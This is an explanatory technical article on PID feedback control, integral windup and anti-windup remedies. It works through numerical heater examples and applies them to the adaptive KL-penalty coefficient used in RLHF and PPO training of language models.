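# PID feedback control, integral windup and overshoot in training against a reward model

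## Feedback controllers and training against a reward model

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller steers a machine toward a target value by reacting to the current gap between the machine's output and the target, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. Engineers use it more than any other feedback algorithm. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID feedback.

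Language model training can contain similar feedback loops. Developers who train a model to score well on a learned measure of quality often add a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Some methods then adjust the penalty's weight step by step until a measured quantity meets a target.

### The feedback loop

In a heated room, the room is the *plant*, the system under control. A thermometer is the *sensor*. The temperature the occupant wants is the *setpoint*, and the gap between the setpoint and the measured temperature is the *error*. The heater is the *actuator*, the part through which the controller acts on the plant. At each step, the controller reads the error and computes a control signal, which sets how much heat the heater delivers. The temperature changes, and the thermometer takes a new reading. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it runs the same hours on a mild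 night and a freezing one. Engineers call this *open-loop control*.

In heating a room, the natural error is setpoint minus measurement, so a positive error means the room needs more heat. Rules for training penalties often use measurement minus setpoint, because a larger control signal lowers the measured quantity.

### The PID law in two forms

Let e(k) be the error at step k, setpoint minus measurement, and u(k) the control signal. The *direct form* of the law is

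u(k) = K_P e(k) + K_I (e(0) + e(1) + … + e(k)) + K_D (e(k) − e(k−1))

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set how strongly the controller reacts to the current error, the sum of errors so far and the latest change in error. Textbooks usually write the control law in continuous time, with an integral and a derivative. A computer reads its sensor at intervals, so it uses a sum and a difference instead, and the length of the interval is absorbed into the gains.

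Subtracting the same equation for step k−1 gives the *incremental form*:

u(k) = u(k−1) + K_P (e(k) − e(k−1)) + K_I e(k) + K_D (e(k) − 2e(k−1) + e(k−2))

The direct and incremental forms produce identical outputs as long as nothing interferes with the control signal. The direct form stores the running sum of errors, while the incremental form stores its last output, which includes that sum. *Reference Implementation of the PID Controller* (Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues, 2024) uses the incremental form in its published code. With this form, limiting the output to the actuator's range also corrects the stored value, and the output does not jump when an operator switches from manual to automatic.

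In the incremental form, a rule that sets the new value to the old value plus a gain times the present error is a pure integral controller, with K_P and K_D at zero. It is easy to mistake for a proportional controller because only the present error appears in it. A proportional controller in this form adds a gain times the *change* in error. Åström and Hägglund (2006), in the chapter *Implementation*, point out that any constant error then produces an increment of zero, so the loop can settle at any value. Their simplest fix is to compute each increment from the output that the direct form would give.

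### Why the integral term exists

A very simple plant is enough to show what proportional control lacks:

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1 (u(k) − x(k))

At every step, the output x moves a tenth of the way toward the control signal u. If u stays at 5, x settles at 5. The output starts at 0, and the setpoint is 8.

Under proportional control alone, u = K_P (8 − x). At rest x equals u, so x = K_P (8 − x), which gives

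x = 8 K_P / (1 + K_P)

With K_P = 1 the plant settles at 4, and with K_P = 3 it settles at 6. The plant needs a control signal of 4 to stay at 4, and a proportional controller with a gain of 1 produces that signal only while the error is 4. If the error fell to zero, the heating would stop. Engineers call the error that remains once the plant settles the *steady-state error*.

A higher gain shrinks the gap without closing it. With K_P = 9 the plant rests at 7.2. Above that gain, x jumps from one side of its resting value to the other at each step, and at K_P = 19 the swings no longer die out, so no stable proportional controller gets this plant within 0.4 of its setpoint. Åström and Murray simulate a slower plant, made of three lags in a row, and find the same pattern. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17% of the setpoint, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. Åström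 and Hägglund (2006), in the chapter *PID Control*, show that measurement noise enters the output through the same factor as the setpoint, so a high gain that makes the output follow the setpoint closely also makes it follow the sensor's errors.

One fix is to add a constant to the control signal. With K_P = 1 and a constant of 8, the example plant rests at 8. Operators of early controllers set this constant, called the "reset", by hand. It is correct only for the conditions under which it was tuned. If a draught takes 2 units off the heater's output, the plant rests at 7 with the same controller.

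The integral term converges to the constant automatically. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.1, the example plant reaches 7.0 after 20 steps and 7.9 after 50, and continues toward 8. At 8 the error is zero, so the proportional term contributes nothing and the sum of past errors stops growing at 80. That sum, multiplied by K_I, gives the whole control signal of 8. With the draught, the sum would grow to 100 and x would still end at 8.

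Suppose the control signal and the error both settle at constant values. If the constant error were not zero, the running sum of errors would change by that amount at every step, and the control signal would never settle. So the error must be zero. Åström and Murray call this the "magic of integral action". They stress that the plant need not be linear and that nobody has to know its equations, as long as there is an equilibrium for the loop to reach. This generality makes the idea attractive for a plant as poorly understood as a language model in training.

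Integral action can also cause *overshoot*. With K_I = 1 instead of 0.1, the example plant passes 8 on the fifth step and climbs to about 11 before it turns back. The sum that built up during the climb is still there when the error reaches zero, and only negative error can reduce it. The overshoot gets worse if the heater is already at full power, because the sum keeps growing even though the heater can't deliver any more, a fault that engineers call integral windup.

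### What the derivative term does, and why noise troubles it

The proportional and derivative terms together equal K_P times (e + T × rate of change of e), where T = K_D/K_P. The expression in brackets is a forecast of the error T steps ahead, assuming the error keeps changing at its present rate. A plant takes time to respond, so a controller that acts only on the present error is always late. The derivative term compensates for some of this delay by reducing the control signal before the output reaches the setpoint. A moderate amount of derivative action damps oscillation, but Åström and Hägglund show in simulation that too much brings it back.

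The main problem with the derivative term is that it amplifies high-frequency noise. If the measurement is sin t + a sin ωt, where sin t is the signal and a sin ωt is noise, its derivative is cos t + aω cos ωt, so the relative size of the noise changes from a to aω. Noise that is 1% of the signal and oscillates a hundred times faster becomes as large as the signal. Designers therefore filter the measurement or limit the derivative's gain, but filtering adds back some of the delay that the derivative is meant to remove.

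Many controllers omit the derivative term. In a survey of boiler-turbine units in Guangdong that Åström and Murray report, 94.4% of the controllers had only proportional and integral terms, and 3.7% had all three. The derivative term can be useful in temperature control, because thermometers have little noise and the controllers can have high gain.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

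Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on qualities that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues developed much of the current method for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles.

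First they collected comparisons. The model wrote four answers to the same prompt, and a person picked the best. They asked for choices rather than scores because people had found it hard to score consistently on an absolute scale. The style tasks used about 5,000 comparisons and the summaries 60,000.

Then they trained a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). Training adjusts it to raise the average of

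log ( exp r(x, y_b) / Σ_i exp r(x, y_i) )

where y_b is the answer that the person picked and the sum runs over all four. The expression is high when the chosen answer scores well above the others. The scores inherit the noise of the judgments behind them. On four-way comparisons for two of the tasks the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the *policy* and written π, starts as a copy of the original, which stays frozen as the *reference model*, ρ. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update rule changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a commercial model, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, but the core of the method is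 the same.

The policy does not train on the reward alone. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π, ρ)

The second part is a penalty on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. To estimate it, one samples answers from the policy and averages the difference between each answer's log probability under the policy and under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats, which means a typical answer is about 3,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model.

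Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, the penalty was also meant to keep the writing coherent and on topic, since the labelers judged only style. In their tests with an automatic sentiment score, policies that moved further from the reference model scored higher but wrote less natural text. Researchers call this pattern of rising scores and falling quality over-optimisation.

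### What β controls

The *KL coefficient* β decides how much drift the policy may trade for reward. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on the subject, derives the exact relation. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the objective is

π_opt(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, put this formula into the objective, which then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_opt). The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when the policy equals π_opt. The best policy is thus the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β).

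Take two answers that the reference model gives equally often, and let the reward model score one of them a single point higher. With β = 10 the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 52% of the time, with β = 1 it does so 73% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.99%. The KL divergence goes from 0.001 to 0.11 to 0.69 nats. The same reward model, with the same opinion of the same two answers, hardly changes the policy in one case and dictates its answer in another. This is the sense in which β sets the strength of optimisation pressure. (It also shows that the plant is far from linear. With only two answers the divergence cannot exceed 0.693 nats, so lowering β below 0.1 has almost no further effect.)

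β works as a price. Drifting one more nat pays as long as it brings in more than β units of reward. The price depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect on π_opt as halving β, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a standard mean and variance for the sake of consistency. Even then a price does not fix a quantity. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare.

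A fixed β is therefore open-loop control of the drift, like the heater on its timer. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues closed the loop by setting a target KL divergence and adjusting β according to the gap between the measured divergence and the target. According to Lambert, most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β, and many 2026 recipes for training models with tools have no KL penalty.

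### The room and the training run side by side

With a KL target in place, the parts of the loop match up as follows.

| Part of the loop | Heated room | RLHF with a KL target |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The room | The policy together with its update rule |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Estimate of KL divergence from a batch of sampled answers |
| Setpoint | Chosen temperature | Chosen KL divergence, such as 8 nats |
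| Error | Setpoint minus measurement | Measurement minus setpoint |
| Actuator | Heater | The KL penalty, with β as the control signal |
| Outside push | Heat loss to the cold air | The reward model's scores, which drive the policy away from the reference model |

In the loop that adjusts β, the sensor measures the KL divergence, not the reward model's score. The reward acts as a steady push that the KL penalty has to balance.

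The score is part of a different loop, formed by the training updates, which has no setpoint. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) treats an algorithm that follows the slope of an objective as a feedback controller that comes to rest wherever the slope is zero. The paper also shows that such a controller can diverge, or end up at a different optimum, if it acts too fast for the plant it drives. The same caution applies to a rule for adjusting β, because the policy needs many updates to respond to a new value.

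A controller could hold the KL divergence at exactly 8 nats for a whole run, and the answers might still get worse if the reward model is wrong about what makes them good. How useful PID control is in training against a reward model depends on which training rules are already integral controllers, whether adding proportional and derivative terms or engineers' remedies for windup improves them, and which failures no controller can fix because the reward model's scores are wrong.

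## Integral windup, saturation and the engineers' remedies

Every actuator has limits, such as a heater's maximum power or a valve's fully open position. When the control signal reaches a limit, the actuator is *saturated*. The computed signal may keep rising, but the plant receives the same input whatever the sensor reads, so the feedback loop is open until the signal returns to the actuator's range.

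It helps to write the computed signal v(k) separately from the applied signal u(k). For a controller with proportional and integral terms, where the error e(k) is setpoint minus measurement,

I(k) = I(k−1) + K_I e(k)

v(k) = K_P e(k) + I(k)

u(k) = v(k), cut off at the actuator's lower and upper limits

Here I(k) is the integral term.

### What counts as windup

*Integral windup* happens when a controller has an integral term, its actuator is saturated, and a persistent error pushes the control signal further past the limit. I(k) then grows at every step, but the growth has no effect on the plant. When the error later changes sign, the actuator does not move until errors of the opposite sign have cancelled the surplus in I(k).

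A purely proportional controller can saturate, but it has no stored sum of past errors, so it leaves the limit as soon as the error is small enough. A slow integral term is also a separate problem from windup. With K_I = 0.1, the example plant crept toward 8 for more than 50 steps, but the control signal never rose above 8.8, so a heater with a maximum of 10 would have followed every change in I(k). A higher gain would fix the slow response. Ordinary overshoot can also occur without saturation.

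A mathematical limit can cause windup just as a physical one can. *A Control Theoretical Approach to Online Constrained Optimization* (Casti, Bastianello and colleagues, 2023) treats the rule that certain penalty weights cannot fall below zero as a saturation that causes windup. Penalties in model training can have the same lower limit.

### The example plant with a limited heater

The plant is again x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1 (u(k) − x(k)), but the heater now delivers between 0 and 10. The gains are K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.5, the setpoint is 8, and x starts at 0.

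At step 0 the error is 8, so I = 4 and v = 12, but the heater delivers only 10. Its output stays at 10 while x climbs, passing 8 at step 16. By then I has reached 24.7. Holding the plant at 8 takes a control signal of 8, all of it from the integral term, so I is nearly 17 too high.

Since v = 8 − x + I, the heater leaves its limit only when x is greater than I − 2. At step 16 that threshold is 22.7, and with this heater x can never exceed 10. *PID Control* calls the range of measurements in which the actuator is not saturated the *proportional band*. Windup moves this band away from the setpoint, and only negative errors bring it back. In the example, the heater does not leave its limit until step 37, when I has fallen to 11.1 and x has peaked at 9.80. x returns to 8 at step 47, dips to 7.66 and then settles.

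Suppose the controller instead lowers I whenever v would exceed 10, just enough to keep v at 10. The heater then leaves its limit at step 13, x peaks at 8.43, and the plant is back at 8 by step 31. The heater, gains and setpoint are unchanged, so windup accounts for 1.37 of the original 1.80 units of overshoot, and the other 0.43 is ordinary overshoot.

A control signal that stays at its limit long after the error has changed sign is a better indication of windup than a high peak, which can also occur without windup. If the heater had no upper limit, the same controller would take x to 9.86, slightly higher than in the run with windup, but x would spend 15 steps above the setpoint instead of 31.

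The delay can be much longer when the setpoint is out of reach. Suppose an operator sets it to 12 and leaves it there for 100 steps. The plant settles at 10, the error stays at 2, and I grows by 1 per step until it reaches 150. The operator then lowers the setpoint to 8. The error is now −2, I falls by 1 per step, and the heater runs at full power for about 138 more steps.

Disturbances cause windup too. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that meets a 6° hill after 5 seconds. Even at full throttle, the engine gives only slightly more torque than it needs to counter gravity, so the speed recovers slowly and the integral term builds up. The error reaches zero at 25 seconds, but the throttle stays at its limit, the car overshoots its set speed, and it settles only at about 40 seconds. *PID Control* simulates an integrating plant, one whose output accumulates the control signal,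 and the signal jumps from one limit to the other several times before the loop settles.

### Conditional integration

The most direct remedy is to stop adding errors while the actuator is saturated:

I(k) = I(k−1) + K_I e(k) if v(k−1) was within the limits, and I(k) = I(k−1) otherwise.

In the example, I reaches 4 at step 0 and stays there while the heater is saturated. As the plant warms up, the error shrinks and v drops to 9.29 at step 3. Integration resumes at step 4 and pushes v past the limit again. It switches on and off several times on the climb to 8. The method has no extra parameter.

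But it can get stuck. Suppose I is 14 when integration stops. The plant rises to 10, where the error is −2 and v is 12. The heater is still saturated, so integration stays off and x stays at 10 indefinitely. *PID Control* gives a version that avoids this by stopping integration only when the new error would push the signal further past the limit. At the upper limit, it still integrates negative errors but not positive ones.

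Other versions switch integration off whenever the error is large, whether or not the actuator is saturated, and they can get stuck in the same way. Åström and Murray set one as an exercise to show how ad hoc switching rules cause trouble when they aren't carefully analyzed.

### Back-calculation

Back-calculation leaves integration on and feeds the excess back into it:

I(k) = I(k−1) + K_I e(k) + K_T (u(k−1) − v(k−1))

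The last term is zero when the actuator delivers what the controller computed. During saturation, it pulls I back toward a value the actuator can deliver. The *tracking gain* K_T sets how much of the excess the term removes per step. Textbooks often give the tracking time T_t instead, which is the sampling interval divided by K_T.

With K_T = 0.5, the example goes as follows. At step 0 the computed signal is 12 and the heater delivers 10, an excess of 2. At step 1 the error adds 3.5 to I and the correction removes 1. If saturation lasts and the error is constant, the additions and the corrections come to cancel each other, which gives

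v = u_limit + (K_I / K_T) e

So v stays a bounded distance beyond the limit. With the unreachable setpoint of 12, v stops at 12. When the operator lowers the setpoint to 8, v drops to 6 at the next step. The unprotected controller kept the heater at full power for 138 steps after the same change.

The main drawback is having to choose K_T. A low value leaves much of the windup in place. A high value makes the integral term sensitive to noise, because one bad reading, amplified by the derivative term, can push v past the limit for a single step and reset I unnecessarily. *PID Control* recommends a tracking time between the derivative time T_d = K_D/K_P and the integral time T_i = K_P/K_I, and reports the rule of thumb T_t = √(T_i T_d). For controllers without a derivative term, a common choice is T_t = T_i, which is 2 steps in the example and gives K_T = 0.5.

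Back-calculation also needs the true value of u. If the actuator has no sensor, the controller has to use a model of the actuator's limits. A model that is too strict leaves part of the actuator's range unused, and one that is too loose allows windup. *Implementation* adds that the correction must use the final control signal. Many industrial systems add a *feedforward* signal, a correction computed directly from a measured disturbance or from the setpoint, after the feedback controller. If the anti-windup rule compares only the feedback part with the limits, the sum of the two signals can saturate and the integral term will still wind up.

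### The incremental form with a limited output

In incremental form, the same controller is

u(k) = u(k−1) + K_P (e(k) − e(k−1)) + K_I e(k), cut off at the limits.

Each step starts from the limited value of the step before, so no excess carries over. For this controller, the rule is the same as back-calculation with K_T = 1, and it gives the same 8.43 peak as the protected run above. The program has to store the limited value, though. If it limits only the copy it sends to the actuator and adds the next increment to the unlimited value, windup returns in full.

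The drawback is that the output can leave saturation too early. At the upper limit, it starts to fall as soon as K_P (e(k) − e(k−1)) + K_I e(k) is negative. That can happen while the error is still positive, because a shrinking error makes the first term negative. In the example, the heater comes off full power at step 13, when x is only 7.46. Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026) find in *Anti-Windup in PID Control* that correcting the whole excess at once usually makes the plant follow setpoint changes less well.

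This is also the oldest remedy, although engineers first got it by accident. In some early controllers a motor drove the valve directly and did the integrating itself, so integration stopped when the valve could turn no further. Makers of later analog controllers had to design protection on purpose, and often kept their methods as trade secrets. When computers replaced analog hardware, engineers met the problem again. *Implementation* attributes this to poor documentation and to the old hardware having provided some good features automatically.

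Sundström and colleagues chose this remedy for their reference code because back-calculation works just as well in practice but has one more parameter to tune. Their code also accepts an external signal that blocks increases in the integral term, decreases, or both.

### A leaky integral

A leaky integral loses a fixed fraction γ of its value at each step:

I(k) = (1 − γ) I(k−1) + K_I e(k)

Under a constant error e, the leaky integral term I levels off at K_I e/γ. With γ = 0.05 and the unreachable setpoint, it stops at 20, whereas the ordinary integral term grows for as long as the operator waits.

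The leak drains the integral even when there is no windup. At rest, a steady error has to replace what leaks out, so 0.05 I = 0.5 e, or I = 10e. The control signal is then 11e, which must equal x, and x is 8 − e. This gives e = 0.67, so the plant rests at 7.33 and the leak has brought back a steady-state error. A smaller γ reduces this error but also weakens the protection against windup.

Lavretsky (2025), in *Integrator Anti-Windup Design for Servo-Controllers with Position Constraints*, avoids this by making the integral term leak only during saturation. The method adds to the integrator's input the smallest correction that satisfies a condition for keeping the computed signal within its limits. Inside the limits, the correction is zero when this condition already holds. At a limit, the integral state decays at a rate that the designer sets, with further terms that depend on the state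 of the plant. Lavretsky proves that the integral state stays bounded and the loop stays stable, provided the plant is stable without control. But the controller needs a model of the plant, and tracking can get worse during saturation. Beyond the proof, the only support so far is a simulation of an aircraft whose elevator can move 10° either way.

### Slower setpoint changes

Raising the setpoint gradually can also prevent saturation. For x to rise by r per step, the plant equation requires u = x + 10r. Near x = 8, a heater with a maximum of 10 can therefore raise x by at most 0.2 per step. When the setpoint rises from 0 to 8 at that rate, the control signal in the example peaks at about 9.6, so the heater never saturates.

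The plant now takes 42 steps to reach 8, up from 16. The calculation also assumes that nothing else disturbs the plant. A draught that takes 2 units off the heater's output raises the required signal to about 11.6, which makes windup possible again. *PID Control* makes both criticisms of setpoint limits, that they tend to be overcautious and that they do not protect against windup caused by disturbances.

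### How the remedies compare

The table shows each rule on the example plant, with the heater limited to 10, the same gains and a final setpoint of 8.

| Rule | Highest x | Step at which x passes 8 | Resting value of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.80 | 16 | 8 |
| Conditional integration | 8.42 | 16 | 8 |
| Back-calculation, K_T = 0.1 | 9.07 | 16 | 8 |
| Back-calculation, K_T = 0.5 | 8.46 | 16 | 8 |
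| Incremental form, limited output | 8.43 | 16 | 8 |
| Leaky integral, γ = 0.05 | 8.82 | 16 | 7.33 |
| Setpoint rising by 0.2 per step | 8.35 | 42 | 8 |

Conditional integration, the limited incremental form and back-calculation with the usual gain perform nearly equally well here. The choice matters much more on other plants. Caparroz and colleagues simulated proportional-integral controllers on plants that have one lag, like the example, plus a pure delay before the control signal has any effect. They scored each remedy by the sum of absolute errors.

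For setpoint changes on plants with a short delay and an aggressive controller, back-calculation with T_t = T_i gave the least error, and correcting the whole excess at once produced as much as 65% more. When the delay was as long as the lag, that order reversed, but the differences were at most 7%. The differences were largest when the plant could not reach the setpoint until the operator changed it. With deep saturation, the wrong remedy could produce 15 times the error of the best one.

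For disturbances, the usual T_t = T_i did badly. The best tracking time was always shorter than the integral time, and Caparroz and colleagues fitted a simple rule to it:

T_t / T_i = 1.5 R − 0.63 c − 0.3

with T_t never less than one sampling interval. R is the fraction of the required change in the control signal that lies beyond the limit, and c is the time constant of the controlled loop divided by that of the plant alone. With c = 0.5 and R = 0.35 the formula is negative, so the controller should remove the whole excess at once. With R = 0.8 it gives a tracking time of about 0.6 T_i. Caparroz and colleagues conclude that no remedy is best everywhere. Any protection is usually far better than none, but the finer choice requires some knowledge of the plant's delay and of how deeply the actuator will saturate.

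### Limits on the rate of change

Many actuators limit the control signal's rate of change as well as its level, so that |u(k) − u(k−1)| cannot exceed some value r. A large valve, for example, may be able to reach any position but need a minute to get there. While the actuator lags behind the computed signal, the integral term accumulates errors that the actuator has not yet had time to correct. This can happen even when the actuator is still moving and well inside its range.

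Suppose the heater in the example has no maximum but can change by only 1 unit per step. With the same gains and a setpoint of 8, the unprotected controller takes x to 16.4. When x passes 8, the heater is delivering 16 or 17 but the computed signal is still close to 40, so the heater's output keeps rising for several more steps and then takes many steps to come back down. Since the heater has no maximum on which to base a fixed cap for the integral term, the cap would have to be chosen with this lag in mind.

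The remedies still work if they use the signal that the actuator actually delivers. In the incremental form, the controller limits each change to 1 unit and stores the result, which lowers the peak from 16.4 to 9.0. Back-calculation needs an actuator model that includes the rate limit, so that u(k−1) − v(k−1) measures the lag as well as any excess over a maximum.

Raising the setpoint gradually makes saturation less likely because it reduces what the controller demands. A rate limit on the actuator instead limits how fast the control signal can move, which restricts the response without reducing that demand. Engineers sometimes add such a limit in software to keep the signal smooth, but it can cause windup even when the actuator is far from its physical limits.

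## The adaptive KL penalty as an integral controller

Because runs with the same fixed β had ended at different KL divergences, Ziegler and colleagues let β vary to hold the divergence at a target:

e(t) = (KL(t) − KL_target) / KL_target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

β(t+1) = β(t) (1 + K_β e(t)), with K_β = 0.1

The error is the measured KL minus the setpoint, divided by the setpoint. A positive error means the policy has drifted too far, so β rises to penalize drift more heavily.

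This rule is an integral controller, which explains both why it can hit its target and why it may overshoot on the way. It has no proportional term, although they called it a "log-space proportional controller" and the label has lasted. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, describes a closely related rule as "smooth proportional control", and *Pixelis* (2026) contrasts its own three-term controller with "pure proportional updates".

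### Why the rule is integral

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log β(t+1) = log β(t) + log(1 + 0.1 e(t))

The cut-off keeps 0.1 e(t) between −0.02 and 0.02, and for numbers that small log(1 + z) is almost the same as z. The difference is at most about 0.0002. Adding up all the steps since the start of training gives

log β(t) ≈ log β(0) + 0.1 (e(0) + e(1) + … + e(t−1))

The control signal is log β, which equals its starting value plus 0.1 times a running sum of errors. *PowerGenie* matches an integral controller exactly, because it multiplies β by exp(α (KL − KL_target)), which adds α times the error to log β at each update.

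This is the incremental form with K_P and K_D at zero, in which only the *change* in log β is proportional to the current error. A true proportional controller with the same gain would be

log β(t) = log β(0) + 0.1 e(t)

With the error clipped to ±0.2, such a controller could never move β more than 2% from its initial value, and β would return to that value whenever the KL divergence reached the target. The developer would need to know the right β in advance, but a controller is useful only because the right β is unknown.

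With integral action, β can settle only once the divergence is at the target. If a seed makes the policy drift faster, the sum of errors grows until β is large enough to compensate. Runs with different seeds can therefore end with the same divergence but different values of β.

Adjusting β on a logarithmic scale also works well because the right value may be 0.3 or 0.003, depending on the reward model. Steps of a fixed percentage cross that range equally easily in either direction and never make β negative.

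An integral controller keeps state between updates, and in this rule that state is β. In a forum thread titled *PPO cur_kl_coeff is not restored*, a user of the training library Ray reported that resuming an interrupted run reset the coefficient to its initial value. A proportional controller has no such state to restore because it computes its output from the current measurement alone. If β had fallen from 0.15 to 0.02 before the interruption, the resumed run would apply a penalty 7.5 times as strong to a policy that had adapted to the weaker one. The library RL4LMs avoids this by saving the current coefficient along with the target.

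### How fast β can move, and how far

The relative error is clipped at ±0.2, so once the KL divergence is more than 20% above or below the target, a larger error doesn't change β any faster. With a target of 8 nats, β rises by 2% per update whether the divergence is 10 nats or 80.

The cut-off limits how fast β can change, but not how far it can move in total. At the maximum rate, β takes about 35 updates to double or halve, and about 115 to change tenfold. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million answers in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 updates. Over that many updates, an error that stayed at −0.2 would divide β by more than 10^17.

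Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's original program, in which β starts at 0.15 and the KL target is 6 nats. Nothing in the update stops β from going arbitrarily low or high. The same is true of the library code in RL4LMs and OpenDILab's *kl controller*.

OpenAI's code calculates K_β by dividing the number of answers in the batch by a constant called the horizon. The horizon is set to 10,000, so a batch of 1,024 gives a gain of 0.10. The documentation for PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* describes the horizon as a factor that controls how aggressively the coefficient changes. For every 10,000 answers, β can change by about a fifth, regardless of batch size. Changing the batch size without changing the horizon therefore changes the integral gain per update. With batches of 64, the gain drops to 0.0064, and halving β takes about 540 updates.

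Gains also vary between projects. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which introduced RL4LMs, gives a K_β of 0.2 for most of its experiments, but the library's code has 0.1.

### The start of training

The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so the KL divergence starts at zero and the relative error starts at −1. The rule clips this error to −0.2, so β falls by 2% per update until the divergence reaches 80% of the target.

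If that takes 100 updates, β ends at 0.98^100 ≈ 0.13 of its initial value, so an initial β of 0.15 would fall to about 0.02. Each update can raise β by at most 2%, so a full recovery takes log(1/0.1326) / log(1.02) ≈ 102 updates even if the KL divergence stays at least 20% above its target throughout. With K_β = 0.2, β would fall to less than 2% of its initial value over the same 100 updates.

Without the cut-off, an error of −1 would lower β by 10% per update, and 100 such updates would reduce it to less than 1/30,000 of its original value.

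The fall in β is appropriate if the initial value was far too high, but it is a problem if the initial value was about right. In that case, the divergence is low because the policy has not had time to move. The controller lowers β anyway, because it cannot distinguish a slow policy from a penalty that is too strong.

As a simplified model, suppose that the reward model's scores for the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the scale Ziegler and colleagues used. Multiplying the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) moves that curve up by 1/β without changing its shape, and the KL divergence between the old curve and the new one is 1/(2β²). A target of 8 nats therefore requires β = 0.25. Suppose also that the policy responds slowly, so that its average score m starts at 0 and closes 2% of the remaining gap to 1/β at each update. The divergence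 along the way is m²/2.

Start β at 0.25, exactly the right value, and compare a fixed β with the controller:

| Update | β under the controller | KL under the controller | KL with β fixed at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.11 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 74 | 0.18 | 15.1 | 4.8 |
| 90 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 5.6 |
| 126 | 0.47 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| 155 | 0.29 | 5.8 | 7.3 |

With a fixed β, the divergence climbs slowly toward the target of 8 nats and never passes it. With the controller, it reaches 8 much sooner, at update 45, but by then β has fallen to 42% of the correct value, 0.25. If β stayed that low, the divergence would eventually settle at 45 nats, so it keeps climbing and peaks at 15.1. β is back at 0.25 by update 90, but the divergence is still far above the target, so β keeps rising to nearly twice the correct value, which pushes the divergence down to 5.8. The oscillations die out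 slowly.

The controller causes all of the overshoot in this example, though the swings would be smaller if we assumed a policy that responds faster. Close to the target, this model oscillates whenever K_β is greater than one eighth of the fraction of the way that the policy moves per update. For a policy that moves 2% of the way, the limit is 0.0025, one fortieth of the gain that Ziegler and colleagues used. A real policy does not follow such a simple equation, and a gain that low would correct a bad initial β very slowly. But in general, an integral controller that acts quickly on a slow plant overshoots, as the heated-room example did with K_I = 1.

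### Whether this is windup

The start of training meets two of the conditions for integral windup: the controller has an integral term, and a persistent error drives it in one direction for a long time. It does not meet the remaining condition, saturation. Each reduction in β weakens the penalty at the next update and leaves the policy freer to drift. The applied control signal always equals the computed one, so no unapplied excess builds up. Once the error changes sign, β starts to rise at the next update, whereas a wound-up heater stays at full power.

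The fall in β is a slow integral term acting on a slow plant, and the resulting overshoot is ordinary overshoot rather than windup in the strict sense. Remedies for windup such as back-calculation act on the gap between the computed and applied signals. Here that gap is always zero, so back-calculation would do nothing.

The cut-off does not cause windup here, because the adaptive KL controller cuts off each error before adding it, so the stored value and the applied value are the same. The rate-limited heater did wind up because its controller stored the sum of the full errors, while the heater could follow only part of that sum.

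The controller comes closer to windup when the policy cannot reach the target, perhaps because the learning rate is too low or because the best-scoring answers lie fewer than 8 nats away. The error then stays negative and β keeps falling. After 500 updates at the maximum rate, a β of 0.15 has become 0.000006, and the penalty for 8 nats of drift is 0.00005 units of reward. Lowering β further has practically no effect on the policy, although log β continues to fall at the same rate. If conditions change and the policy starts to drift too far, β needs about 510 updates at the maximum rate to return to 0.15, and for most of that time the penalty is too weak to matter. This long delay also occurs in ordinary windup, although here the actuator loses its influence without reaching a hard limit.

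β can truly saturate only if it has a limit, and some recent methods set one. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) keeps β between 0.01 and 5, and *PowerGenie* also bounds β above and below. *Beyond Importance Sampling* applies the limit to the stored value, as in the limited incremental form described earlier, so its β can saturate but cannot accumulate excess beyond the limit.

### PPO's doubling rule

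The idea of adjusting a KL penalty is older than RLHF for language models. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm with which Ziegler and colleagues updated their policy, came with an adaptive penalty of its own. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, measure the divergence d after each policy update and compare it with a target:

- if d is less than d_target / 1.5, halve β;
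- if d is more than 1.5 × d_target, double β;
- otherwise leave β alone.

This is also integral action on log β. The error has only three possible values, so each update adds log 2 to log β, subtracts it or leaves log β unchanged. The current β therefore depends on how many updates were too large minus how many were too small. Because β does not change while the KL divergence is between 67% and 150% of its target, the loop can settle anywhere in that range, and zero steady-state error is no longer guaranteed.

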